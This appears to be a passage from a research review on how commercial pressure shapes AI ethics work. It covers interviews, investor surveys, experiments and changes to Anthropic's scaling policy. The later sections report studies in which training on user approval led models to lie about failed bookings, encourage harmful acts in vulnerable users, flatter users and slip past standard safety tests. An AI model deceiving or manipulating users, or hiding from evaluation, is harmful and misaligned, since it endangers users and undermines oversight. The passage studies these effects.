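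Work that fitted none of these arguments often made no progress. One engineer wanted a social media platform to promote better local civic content, but the product team objected that such a small part of the platform would not affect its main targets. Another interviewee, whose team had switched from making AI systems easier to understand to working on legal compliance, felt that the team was now doing right by the company rather than by the people who used its products. The study's title adapts the software development term "minimum viable product", which means the simplest version of a product that a company can release.

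### From an outside demand to an unfinished test

The interviews suggest a common sequence. Someone outside the company wants growth or a quick launch, and the company turns this demand into a target. The target leads to a deadline, and the team drops or postpones any ethical work it cannot finish in time. No single study followed one demand through every step, so the sequence is pieced together from different companies.

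Founders give the most direct evidence of how outside demands become company targets. One told Winecoff and Watkins that AI, unlike much ordinary software, needs specialised expertise, costly data and continuous checks after release. Investors who value an AI company like an ordinary software company may then set timelines or performance targets that it cannot meet with sound methods.

In larger companies, product teams plan in periods of two weeks to three months, while ethics staff want to look much further ahead. One interviewee told Ahlawat and colleagues that a warning about possible harm could not compete with a promise to raise the main metric 20% by the end of the quarter. Successful fixes are also hard to demonstrate, because nobody can count the harms they prevented. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this neglect of work that is hard to measure.

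Deadlines limit what anyone can do about a problem. At a company with clear ethics guidelines and a formal release procedure, one scientist joined a major project three months before its launch and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." Another interviewee said they had largely given up recommending slow remedies, such as collecting new data, because nearly all product teams left ethics until the end. A product manager on an ethics team said that some product teams even kept their release dates secret.

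Stanford HAI reports that the manager in charge sometimes refused when ethics staff asked for more time. Product teams often chose a quick fix instead. One company rushed out a list of blocked terms before publicly demonstrating its new products, and the list broke other company systems. Postponed work can easily stay postponed because the next release has its own deadline. Two people who worked on generative AI at different companies said colleagues had known before release about some of the problems that later dominated the news, but had not prioritized fixing them.

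*Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2023) describes earlier research by Madaio and others in which pressure to release products quickly discouraged AI practitioners from raising ethical concerns. If this is common, counting only the objections that managers rejected would understate the effect of deadlines.

For the doctoral dissertation *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine people about bias, all of whom design, develop or govern AI systems. They said that they had to justify work on fairness in workplaces driven by deadlines, budgets and performance targets, and that their original intentions weakened as projects went on. Nine interviews are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that the problem has persisted since the 2023 studies.

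The evidence is weakest on where large companies' targets come from. Ethics staff see the targets and deadlines, but seldom the conversations between executives and investors that may have led to them. Interviewees in 2023 talked about a weak economy and a race to add generative AI to products. Investors could have demanded that race, but executives could also have joined it because they feared their rivals or were enthusiastic about the technology.

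Some ethical work also fails for largely internal reasons. Ahlawat and colleagues heard that academic methods for testing fairness often assume that a company knows its users' demographics, but many companies do not have this information. Some companies also kept such poor records of their AI models that nobody fully understood how the models worked.

A study of a public body helps separate commercial pressure from other difficulties. Rattay, Vakkuri and colleagues (2025), in *Why do we do this?*, observed a technical team in the government of a major European city, which has no shareholders to satisfy. The city had developed its own toolkit to help staff notice and discuss ethical problems. Staff who used it noticed more problems but became less certain about who was responsible for dealing with them, which made them anxious and frustrated. Rattay and colleagues call this moral stress, a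 psychological term for the distress people feel when they doubt they can meet their moral obligations. A company without investor pressure might still have this problem if it never settled who was responsible for ethical decisions.

### Who took part in the interviews

People with a grievance may be more willing than others to give an interview about ethics at work, but people in the worst positions may stay silent for fear that their employer will recognise them. Many of the people who spoke to Ahlawat and colleagues wanted to keep the name of their company or team private. The two biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

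The studies of ethics teams also lack the other side of the argument, since most of the product managers interviewed worked on ethics themselves. Managers who refused to delay a launch might say that the ethics team raised the problem too late, or that its solution would not have worked.

The studies are not fully independent of each other. Winecoff worked on both the startup interviews and *Minimum Viable Ethics*, and all three of the larger interview studies use the idea of decoupling. Before the interviews began, Ali expected to find a gap between policy and practice. Researchers who look for decoupling are more likely to notice it, but their expectations are unlikely to have produced the instruction that the scientist received three months before launch.

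The developers of the most capable AI models are probably underrepresented. The interviewees and their companies are anonymous, so readers cannot tell how many worked on such models. The eight companies in *Minimum Viable Ethics* were mainly social media or enterprise companies, and its interviews ended in July 2023. Ali's interviewees came from some of the largest technology companies, but these can employ thousands of people who do not work on their most advanced models.

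Some of the findings may also be out of date. Winecoff and Watkins published their study in 2022, before the boom in generative AI. Ahlawat and colleagues did their interviews when the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal. The law was the best argument ethics staff had, so those at companies that sell in Europe may now have a stronger position. But the practitioners in Malone-Gawu's more recent study still described ethical standards as largely voluntary and unevenly enforced, and many wanted more regulation.

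Interviews with a few dozen people cannot show how many employees have ethical concerns, or how often raising a concern makes a difference. A large survey would be better. In 2023 David Widder and colleagues published *It's about power*, a study of the ethical concerns software engineers have and what they feel able to do about them. The title fits what ethics staff said about their lack of authority. Ahlawat and colleagues thought there were too few AI ethics staff for a large survey of them to be feasible in 2023, but recommended such surveys for the future.

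### What investors say they believe

In surveys, most investors say that responsible AI matters financially, though some founders' accounts of venture capital suggest that investors have little interest in it.

Venture capital firms get most of their money from institutions such as pension funds, university endowments and state funds, known as limited partners. *Investors Backing Venture Capital Are Concerned by the Social Impact of AI* (Fehlinger, 2025) reports on a survey of limited partners in Europe and North America. *Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026) reports on a related survey of 56 venture capital investors, who answered between September 2025 and February 2026. The table also uses figures from two articles about the 2026 survey, ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*, by its research lead, Oliver Nixon, and UK Private Capital's *Field Notes from SuperReturn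 Venture* (2026). ESG stands for environmental, social and governance issues, and due diligence means the checks investors make before buying a stake.

| | Limited partners, 2025 | Venture capital investors, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Believe that failing to address the harms of data and AI is a significant long-term investment risk | 75% | No figure |
| Believe that companies with stronger responsible AI practices are more likely to succeed financially | No figure | 73% |
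| Have enough in-house expertise on responsible AI | 19% | 27% |
| Have enough expertise, or feel confident, on ESG in general | 75% | 74% |
| Rate their own firm's assessment of AI risk as "good" | No figure | 14% |
| Include responsible AI in due diligence | No figure | Fewer than half |

Both groups were much more confident in their beliefs about responsible AI than in their ability to judge it. Of the 56 venture capital investors, about 41 expected responsible companies to do better, but only about eight thought their own firm was good at assessing the risks.

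Limited partners could in principle check on the venture capital firms they fund. But they tend to rely on those firms' expertise and admit that they cannot properly evaluate that expertise, according to ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI is top of mind for big institutional LPs*, by Johannes Lenhard and Nixon, who worked on the 2025 study. A companion chatbot company could therefore have two layers of investors who care about users' wellbeing, each assuming that someone else has looked into it.

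The number of limited partners behind the 2025 percentages is uncertain. Lenhard and Nixon say they spoke to 26 institutions, but no whole number out of 26 rounds to 75%. The smallest group that fits all the published percentages is 16, in which case the 19% with enough expertise would be three institutions.

In December 2025, Reframe Venture, which ran the 2026 survey, asked its newsletter readers to fill in the anonymous questionnaire and pass it on to other investors. Fifty people had answered by then, and the organisers hoped for 100 but ended up with 56. People who read a newsletter about responsible investing and spend ten minutes on a survey about it probably care more about the subject than most investors do. The share of all venture capitalists who check for responsible AI may well be lower than the survey suggests.

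The organisers also had an interest in the results. Reframe Venture ran the survey with Project Liberty Institute and ImpactVC, and all three promote responsible or socially beneficial investment. Together they had released a due diligence toolkit for investors in December 2025, and Reframe Venture also offers training. A finding that investors care about responsible AI but lack the skills to assess it benefits anyone who provides such tools. The finding could still be correct, and the low figures for expertise are easier to believe than the high figures for concern, since people seldom understate their own skills.

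Answering the question about financial success also committed respondents to nothing. An investor can sincerely believe that responsible companies do better in the long run and still want this particular company to launch next month. "Responsible AI" is also a broad term, and Nixon's examples of why it pays are mostly things that business customers want for themselves, such as security, reliability and careful handling of data. Fewer customers will pay to prevent harm to other people. Similarly, 91% of respondents saw a significant opportunity in tools and services that make AI more trustworthy, but investing in a company that sells safety tests is different from letting another company delay its launch to finish them.

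There are some signs of helpful pressure from limited partners, the investors who fund venture capital firms. About half of the venture capital investors expected limited partners to bring up responsible AI the next time their firms sought money, and Nixon reports that American limited partners have begun to ask direct questions about AI risk. A firm that had to answer such questions to get funding would have a reason to ask them of startups.

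### What investors check

Earlier evidence on venture capital firms' practices is less encouraging. *Engaging Venture Capital GPs on ESG* (2023), published by ILPA, an association of limited partners, cites a 2021 review of 122 venture capital firms, in which only 16% to 24% took ESG issues into account in their investment practices. One reason, according to ILPA, is that some firms believed these checks could cause delays, particularly when investors were competing for a deal. Venture capitalists therefore face a version of the pressure they put on startups, since a firm that spends extra time on ethical questions may lose the investment to one that does not ask them.

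Amnesty International's *Silicon Shadows* (2023), written with the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, instead looked for public evidence of such checks. The two organisations examined the ten largest venture capital firms that had invested in generative AI, along with two start-up accelerators, which give young companies money and training. They scored each on its public commitments, its formal policies, its due diligence and its support for the companies it had invested in. Each category was worth up to four points, with half marks for measures partly in place or still in preparation.

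Nine of the twelve firms scored zero out of 16. Techstars, an accelerator, scored 12, Insight Partners 8 and General Catalyst 6. Only Techstars stated that it checked for human rights issues when deciding whether to invest. The nine firms that scored zero accounted for 88 of the 109 generative AI investments that the researchers counted, although more than one firm may have invested in the same startup.

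A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of any activity. They relied mainly on the firms' websites, and wrote to all twelve in May 2023 and again in November but got no replies. Amnesty International acknowledges that some firms may make checks they do not publish, or deal with human rights under a heading such as risk management. It campaigns for laws that would make human rights due diligence compulsory, so it is not a neutral observer. But its scoring rules are public, and the firms had two chances to dispute their scores.

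At least one prominent investor rejects the whole approach. Amnesty International quotes Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who described a campaign against technology that goes by names such as "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". His firm was one of the nine that scored zero. An investor with these views would probably not answer a survey about responsible AI, which is another reason to doubt that the 56 respondents are typical.

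Amnesty International says that venture capitalists can often affect how the startups they fund are run, while ILPA points out that they usually own only a minority of the shares and may have limited influence. Both could be true, because a founder who needs to raise more money next year has good reason to listen even to a small shareholder.

None of this evidence measures the pressure founders complained about. According to Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI*, the 2026 survey covered investors' due diligence skills, how they assess a company's data and governance, their understanding of regulation, and what limited partners expect of them. The list does not include the growth targets and launch dates that investors set after buying a stake. An investor could do well on all of these topics and still press the maker of a companion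 chatbot for higher retention.

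## Controlled experiments on developers and on AI models

Experiments on software developers tend to test remedies, such as a code of ethics, and apply little or no pressure. Researchers can apply more pressure to an AI model by training it with a commercial incentive, and can then compare it with the version they started from.

### Reading a code of ethics

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, affects what developers say they would do. The researchers asked 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 American professionals with at least five years of experience to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half of them read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical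 standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text.

Everyone then responded to 11 scenarios, most of which the researchers adapted from questions on a programmers' forum. The topics included collecting users' data and being honest with customers. In one, the participant could either copy work data onto a personal hard drive to keep working at home or stay late at the office. Participants chose one of two actions or said they were unsure.

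Seeing the code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers to any scenario. But with about 50 professionals in each group, the study could reliably detect an effect among them only if the code changed roughly a quarter of the answers to a scenario. The comparison group had also just read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured what a detailed code adds to a general reminder. Several earlier experiments outside software found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, while others found no effect.

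One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars pollute less when it detected an official inspection. The published counts imply that 42 of the 105 professionals would have written test-evading software, including 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics. (The results table does not label the two answers, but only one reading fits what the researchers report about the students.) Yet 100 of the 105 thought ethical behaviour was probably or definitely important for success in an organisation, so at least 37 of them thought this and would still have written the software. A general belief in ethics was a poor guide to this choice, which is also a reason to be cautious about the investor surveys.

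Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards. None of them would have written the software, but 12 of the other 44 would have. McNamara and colleagues suggest that well-known scandals might influence developers more than a code of ethics does, but students who follow such news may already have cared more about ethics.

Participants in this experiment did not risk losing a job or a customer, and reading a code does not make it safer to refuse an order. The experiment did not test the binding code proposed by Strümke and colleagues, which would protect developers who refuse. In an announcement by NC State (2018), the researchers' university, Murphy-Hill still called maintaining a robust code admirable, but asked what else the profession could do to promote ethical behaviour.

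The researchers had first tried interviewing people about ethical decisions they had made at work, but concluded that participants might not remember such decisions or be comfortable discussing them face to face. The interview studies of founders and ethics staff may have missed some of the worst cases for the same reasons.

### Requiring an ethics method

A company can also require its teams to follow a procedure and write down what they decide. Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design*, studied five teams of four or five students at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland. Their course required each team to design a futuristic product, build a prototype, and use RESOLVEDD, a nine-step method from business ethics for working through a moral problem and justifying the decision.

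The students did not like the method. They cared more about whether their product would be useful and viable, and they doubted that anyone would benefit from the documents they had to write. But they wrote them, which left a record of each decision and the reasons for it. The requirement also made them think more about their own responsibility. The teams adapted the method by making group discussions their main way of dealing with ethical issues, and these discussions seemed effective.

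The method did not settle who would be accountable if a product caused harm. Some students argued that they were not accountable because they had only made a prototype, and some passed the responsibility on to the user.

Vakkuri and colleagues distinguish affective commitment, in which people believe in what they are doing, from normative commitment, in which they feel obliged to do it. The students had only normative commitment to the method. The researchers concluded that such commitment brings immediate results but ends when the outside pressure does. This fits what ethics staff told Ahlawat and colleagues about product teams that stopped cooperating when money was tight. But Vakkuri and colleagues describe no follow-up after the course, so their conclusion is closer to a prediction than a finding. They also had no comparison group working without the method, so some of the students' sense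 of responsibility could have come from the course itself.

The study suggests that an app store could get useful work out of the companion chatbot firm's engineers even if they had no interest in user dependence. It also suggests that a firm that rewarded its engineers for completed forms could get forms with little careful thought behind them, because thought is much harder to check than documents. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict the same result.

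### Data, deadlines and bonuses

Experiments that vary deadlines, bonuses or managers' instructions for people who build AI are hard to find. A close example is *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020), in which about 400 AI engineers each built an algorithm to predict people's mathematics scores. The researchers randomly varied the engineers' incentives, data, awareness of bias and technical knowledge of AI ethics.

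Some engineers received data that represented the whole population. Others received data made up of people who fit common expectations about who is good at mathematics, which *Biased Programmers or Biased Data*, a summary from Columbia University's business school, calls a "dataset of convenience". The researchers also tried reminding engineers about bias and giving them a short guide to correcting for unrepresentative samples.

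Biased predictions came mostly from biased data, according to the abstract of *Biased Programmers?*. About a third of the benefit of better data was indirect, apparently because it encouraged engineers to work more. Engineers with better data spent more hours on their algorithms, according to VentureBeat's *Columbia researchers find white men are the worst at reducing AI bias*.

Good data takes time and money to collect. If the experiment's results hold in practice, a tight schedule could make a system more biased without changing anyone's values, because engineers would have to use whatever data the company already had.

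Experimenters can create deadlines and financial risk for little money. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) describes an experiment in which 302 people judged whether reviews were genuine, with help from an AI adviser. In some rounds they had 30 seconds to earn a 50-cent bonus for a correct answer, and in others they lost 80 cents for each mistake. The participants were using AI rather than building it, but a similar design could test how engineers divide their time between finishing a product and checking it.

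### Training models to win customers

Researchers can put an AI model under pressure by describing the pressure in a prompt. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes an experiment that gave seven recent models prompts about lack of time, repeated failure and criticism, or a threat of shutdown. But a company's need for customers affects a model mainly through training, when the company rewards the model for whatever customers respond to.

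In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested the effects of such training on two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with about 8 billion parameters. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from the biographies of real candidates, and social media posts from news articles. For each task, El and Zou instructed the models to be persuasive or popular but to stay faithful to the source.

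In the sales task, a model wrote two pitches for the same product. Twenty shoppers simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini read both, commented on them and chose one. El and Zou trained the model on the pitch that most shoppers chose and discarded the other. In a second version, they also trained the model to predict the shoppers' comments, which could help it learn why a pitch had worked. They used 1,024 products for training and another 1,024 for testing, and did the same with simulated voters and readers.

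They then used a stronger model, GPT-4o, to check the test messages for harmful content. The table shows the percentage of messages GPT-4o flagged, with the relative change from the original model in brackets.

| Harm and model | Before training | Trained on preferred messages | Also trained on comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales, Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57%) | 1.27% (+40%) |
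| Misrepresentation in sales, Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+6%) | 2.60% (+14%) |
| Populism in elections, Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12%) | 29.87% (+12%) |
| Populism in elections, Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6%) | 24.97% (+8%) |
| Disinformation in elections, Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22%) | 7.23% (+27%) |
| Disinformation in elections, Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26%) | 6.41% (+26%) |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media, Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+6%) | 1.86% (+16%) |
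| Unsafe encouragement on social media, Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+27%) | 1.37% (+40%) |
| Disinformation on social media, Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139%) | 4.79% (+189%) |
| Disinformation on social media, Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−15%) | 5.53% (−29%) |

Averaged over the two kinds of training, harm rose in nine of the ten rows and fell only for Llama's social media disinformation. In one example, a trained model (Llama or Qwen) wrote a pitch for a watch case that mentioned soft silicone, though the product description did not give the material. In another, a post reported 80 deaths in a bombing, though the article gave the toll as at least 78.

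Most of the rates stayed low. The 57% increase in Qwen's misrepresentation was a rise from about nine misleading pitches in 1,024 to about 15. That increase would still matter to a large company, since a million such pitches would include roughly 5,000 more misleading ones.

The definitions of harm are also debatable. The disinformation checks flagged any number not in the source, so they would flag a true figure from the model's memory and miss a false claim with no number. The populism check counted phrases such as "fight for the people", which are ordinary in campaign speeches and were common before training. El and Zou say populism is harmful because it oversimplifies issues and divides people, but many voters and politicians would disagree. Human checkers agreed with GPT-4o on 16 of 20 messages for unsafe encouragement and on 18 of 20 for each of the other harms.

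### Whether harm was the price of success

El and Zou named their result after Moloch, which the writer Scott Alexander used in a 2014 essay as a symbol of competition that makes everyone sacrifice what they value. The name suggests that the models succeeded through dishonesty, which is a stronger claim than the data support.

Success was measured by how often simulated audiences preferred the trained model's message to the original model's, so an equally good model would win 50% of the time. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57% in the version that won only 50.1% of its sales contests, so the extra dishonesty brought almost no gain. Llama won about 52.5% of its social media contests while its disinformation fell. When Llama learned from shoppers' comments as well as their choices, it won 55.9% of its sales contests, though only about 0.3% more of its pitches were misleading. Such a small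 increase cannot explain most of a gain of nearly six percentage points, so shoppers must mainly have liked something else, perhaps livelier writing.

If so, a company might be able to remove the misleading pitches and keep most of the extra sales. El and Zou suggest checking for harm during training, but warn that no set of checks would catch everything.

The paper's summary makes the trade-off look simpler than it is. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but in the detailed results the gain came from one kind of training and the rise from the other. The summary's election figures also combine results from two models.

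El and Zou also showed 38 real people pairs of pitches for 49 products, with one pitch in each pair from the original Llama and one from the version trained on comments, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, very close to the rate among simulated shoppers. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large if all 925 choices were independent, but each person made about 24 of them. The test shows that training on simulated shoppers can make a pitch more persuasive to real ones. Few of the pitches were dishonest, so the test does not show that people preferred the dishonest ones.

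The results also depended on the audience. The original simulated audience was made up of characters with short biographies, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models were again more popular, and misrepresentation rose by an average of 18% and populism by 19%. But disinformation in elections hardly changed on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by about 6%.

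El and Zou tested the effect of rewarding whatever an audience prefers, which a company with no competitors could also do. During training, each model competed only with another draft of its own, and no rival threatened to take its market. The experiment therefore did not test a contest between companies like the one in the race models, though it is often easy to read it that way.

### Flattery and trust

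Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied what people reward when they ask an AI model for personal advice. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

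They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. People who talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

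They nevertheless rated the quality of its answers 9% higher and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher, and they trusted it more. If the companion firm compared two such chatbots, its product manager would see better ratings and perhaps more returning users, but the firm's data would not include the apologies that users never made.

In another experiment, researchers told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from AI. People trusted the reply less when they thought it came from AI, but it influenced their judgement about as much. A label reminding users that they are talking to a machine would therefore probably not solve the problem.

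The disapproving chatbot was rather harsh, however. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, it was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever they were. People may prefer flattery to condemnation without preferring it to balanced advice. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral chatbot, and explain that people often took neutral answers as approval. They also asked people whether they would return, but didn't measure whether they did.

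### Training on users' ratings

If users reward flattery, a company that trains its model on their ratings may make the model more flattering. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using simulated users who gave each conversation the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to be safe, and repeatedly trained it to produce more of what users liked.

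They chose four situations in which they expected trouble:

- A user seeking a therapist's advice wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and likes answers that support the idea.
- A user asks the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user cannot see the error.
- A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and will enjoy it at first.
- A user asks about politics and likes to hear their own opinion.

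Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. The model encouraged drug use, theft and violence when users wanted encouragement. It told users that failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of travelling so that the failure would not matter. It agreed with users' political views, however extreme. Nobody had instructed the model to act this way, and it had behaved well in nearly all of these situations before this training.

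These effects are far larger than the ones El and Zou later found. One likely reason is that Williams and colleagues built situations in which harmful answers earned the best ratings, whereas an honest pitch for a watch case can sell well. Williams and colleagues admit that the users in the third situation were unrealistic, but argue that their results do not require most users to behave this way.

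To test that claim, they made only some of the therapy users reward harmful answers. The model saw a short description of each user, which described these users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot and the rest as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage them in harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also did so in versions where the descriptions called no one gullible. The result is alarming for the companion firm because its most dependent users are the ones its promise is meant to protect, and an average over all users would barely show the harm.

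### Attempts to prevent the harm

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix in ordinary safety training data, up to 75% of the total. In the therapy task this did little to reduce the harm, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. A company that relied on those scores would have underestimated the problem.

The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped. In the booking task, it stopped the trained model from lying about failed bookings but made it more likely to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. The researchers tried several versions of the filter, and none was clearly best.

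Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often failed to detect the harmful models even without these remedies. When only 2% of therapy users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same on these tests as the original. To detect the harm, testers would have had to look at conversations like the ones used in training, which an outside evaluator usually cannot do.

The researchers also had models write out their reasoning before answering. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, by analogy with people who find arguments for what they already want to do. They caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it actually reached an answer. Such explanations could make harmful advice from a company's model look well considered to anyone who reviewed it.

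Similar harm appeared in larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters. All these models are much weaker than the best models of 2026, and the experiments do not show whether stronger ones would behave better. Williams and colleagues expect more powerful training methods to make manipulation more effective. El and Zou point out that real users, unlike simulated ones, can draw on outside knowledge and punish a model for making things up.

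Williams and colleagues did not train on real users because it would have been expensive and possibly unethical. But they cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training models on human evaluators' approval could lead the models to mislead those evaluators about factual and programming questions. This makes it less likely that the harm comes only from how AI models imitate people.

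### From a trained model to a product

Rewarding a model for approval can therefore produce harm that nobody requested, even if the model has been told to be truthful or was earlier trained to be safe. A well-meaning design team could break its stated goals this way without deciding to. The companion firm's engineers would only have to reward the bot for good ratings and assume its instructions would keep it honest.

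These experiments don't show whether a company would release the resulting models, because the researchers chose what to reward and nobody had to decide whether a trained model was fit to sell. A company can change the reward, add checks, or abandon a model that fails them. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on campaign speeches through OpenAI's service, the company's safety system rejected the job, although it let them train the model on sales pitches and social media posts.

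Staff could release a harmful model without knowing about the harm, which is quite plausible given the weak results of standard tests, or they could know and release it anyway. OpenAI released an excessively flattering update to GPT-4o in 2025, so such a model can reach the public, but training experiments cannot show what the company's staff knew or why they released it.

Researchers could study how pressure affects release decisions by showing product managers the same test results, in which a new model gets higher user ratings but gives slightly more harmful advice, and asking whether to release it or delay it for more work. They could randomly vary whether the manager's bonus depends on the launch date, whether a rival has just launched, and whether an ethics reviewer can block the release. Even if the managers had little at stake, the differences between the groups would measure the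 effect of pressure on people who knew about the harm.

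## Documented cases of investors, rivals and business partners

When a company weakens or skips a safety commitment, outsiders usually have to infer the reasons from its policies, financial filings and the accounts of former staff. Anthropic is a partial exception because it published its old promise, the new wording and its reasons for the change.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), introduced in September 2023, originally set out the safeguards required for each level of model capability, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If a model was about to reach the next level and the safeguards were not ready,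 Anthropic would have to pause.

The first version of the promise let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", according to Williams and Freund, who wrote *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* for the research organisation GovAI. From October 2024, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Many people still took the promise as binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them.

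Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the promise. The table compares it with the previous version and with version 3.4, from July 2026.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall short | Anthropic does not train or deploy the model | Anthropic promises to delay only in certain competitive situations | Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too |
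| Security against theft by hostile states | A commitment for more capable future models | A recommendation for the whole industry | No change |
| Models that could automate AI research | Anthropic must make the case that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | Anthropic must carry out certain safety projects and publish a risk report | No change in these duties, but a new definition of such models |
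| Outside review | Anthropic seeks expert input on its assessments | Compulsory if a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits important information | Also compulsory if Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it |

Anthropic argued in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that catastrophic risk depends on the whole industry. If it paused while others continued without strong safeguards, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research. This concern is like the fear of testing alone in the two-firm example, but Anthropic thinks its restraint could hurt the public as well as its sales.

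Outsiders cannot easily check the argument. It assumes that rivals would continue at about the same speed, and that Anthropic's place among the leaders reduces the danger from other companies' models by more than its own models add. Any developer that considers itself more careful than the rest could argue the same way, and if they all did, nobody would pause. Anthropic also conceded that the situation "has not yet arisen". It was reacting to what it expected rivals to do, and no investor or customer is known to have demanded the change.

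Anthropic had a second reason. Under the old policy, the company had an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. The timing makes this reason hard to dismiss. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) reported on 10 February that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but that it was becoming harder to be confident of this. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to show that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced that threshold with a higher one and removed the obligation.

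The dates are consistent with Anthropic having dropped a rule just before it became burdensome, but they also allow a more charitable reading. Anthropic had found the rule too subjective to apply, and it still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

### What Anthropic promised instead

In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic still promises that if it has a clear lead, it will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. If every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, Anthropic promises to delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. It also says it will make a significant effort to copy any rival's better safeguard that it could adopt at a similar cost, but won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

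Neither promise to delay applies in a close race with one careless rival, when a company would be most tempted to rush. Both also cover only highly capable models. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), these are models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or whose help with research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that models do not meet the second test if they greatly speed up research but other factors offset this, leaving the overall pace of progress unchanged.

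Version 3.0 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that Anthropic says are not hard commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the change by someone who helped devise policies like the RSP, says these policies were originally meant partly to make developers work urgently on safeguards. A company that cannot release its next model until the safeguards are ready has a commercial reason to finish them. A roadmap provides a weaker reason, since a company that misses a goal faces only some embarrassment.

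Anthropic has met some of its goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October it completed an automated system for finding ways around its filters on biological weapons, almost three months early. The system was meant to do at least as well as all the outsiders the company pays to look for such weaknesses. The goal was demanding, but Anthropic set it and also judged whether it had succeeded.

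The other main addition is a Risk Report every three to six months. If Anthropic goes ahead with a model partly because rivals' models are just as dangerous, it must publish its comparison with those rivals, and both its board and the Trust must approve the report. This could give outsiders a dated record of competition influencing a decision, although Anthropic can redact the public version. Anthropic previously had to share the full text with all staff who had regular clearance, but version 3.4 requires it to share the text with at least 200 employees.

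Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's new policy. They thought a company that had publicly promised to pause would face more scrutiny if it released a dangerous model, and that a real pause might have pushed governments to act. They also worried that the 11 other companies with similar policies would weaken theirs without adding anything in return. They thought Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, and should have pushed harder for regulation if it believed only collective action would work.

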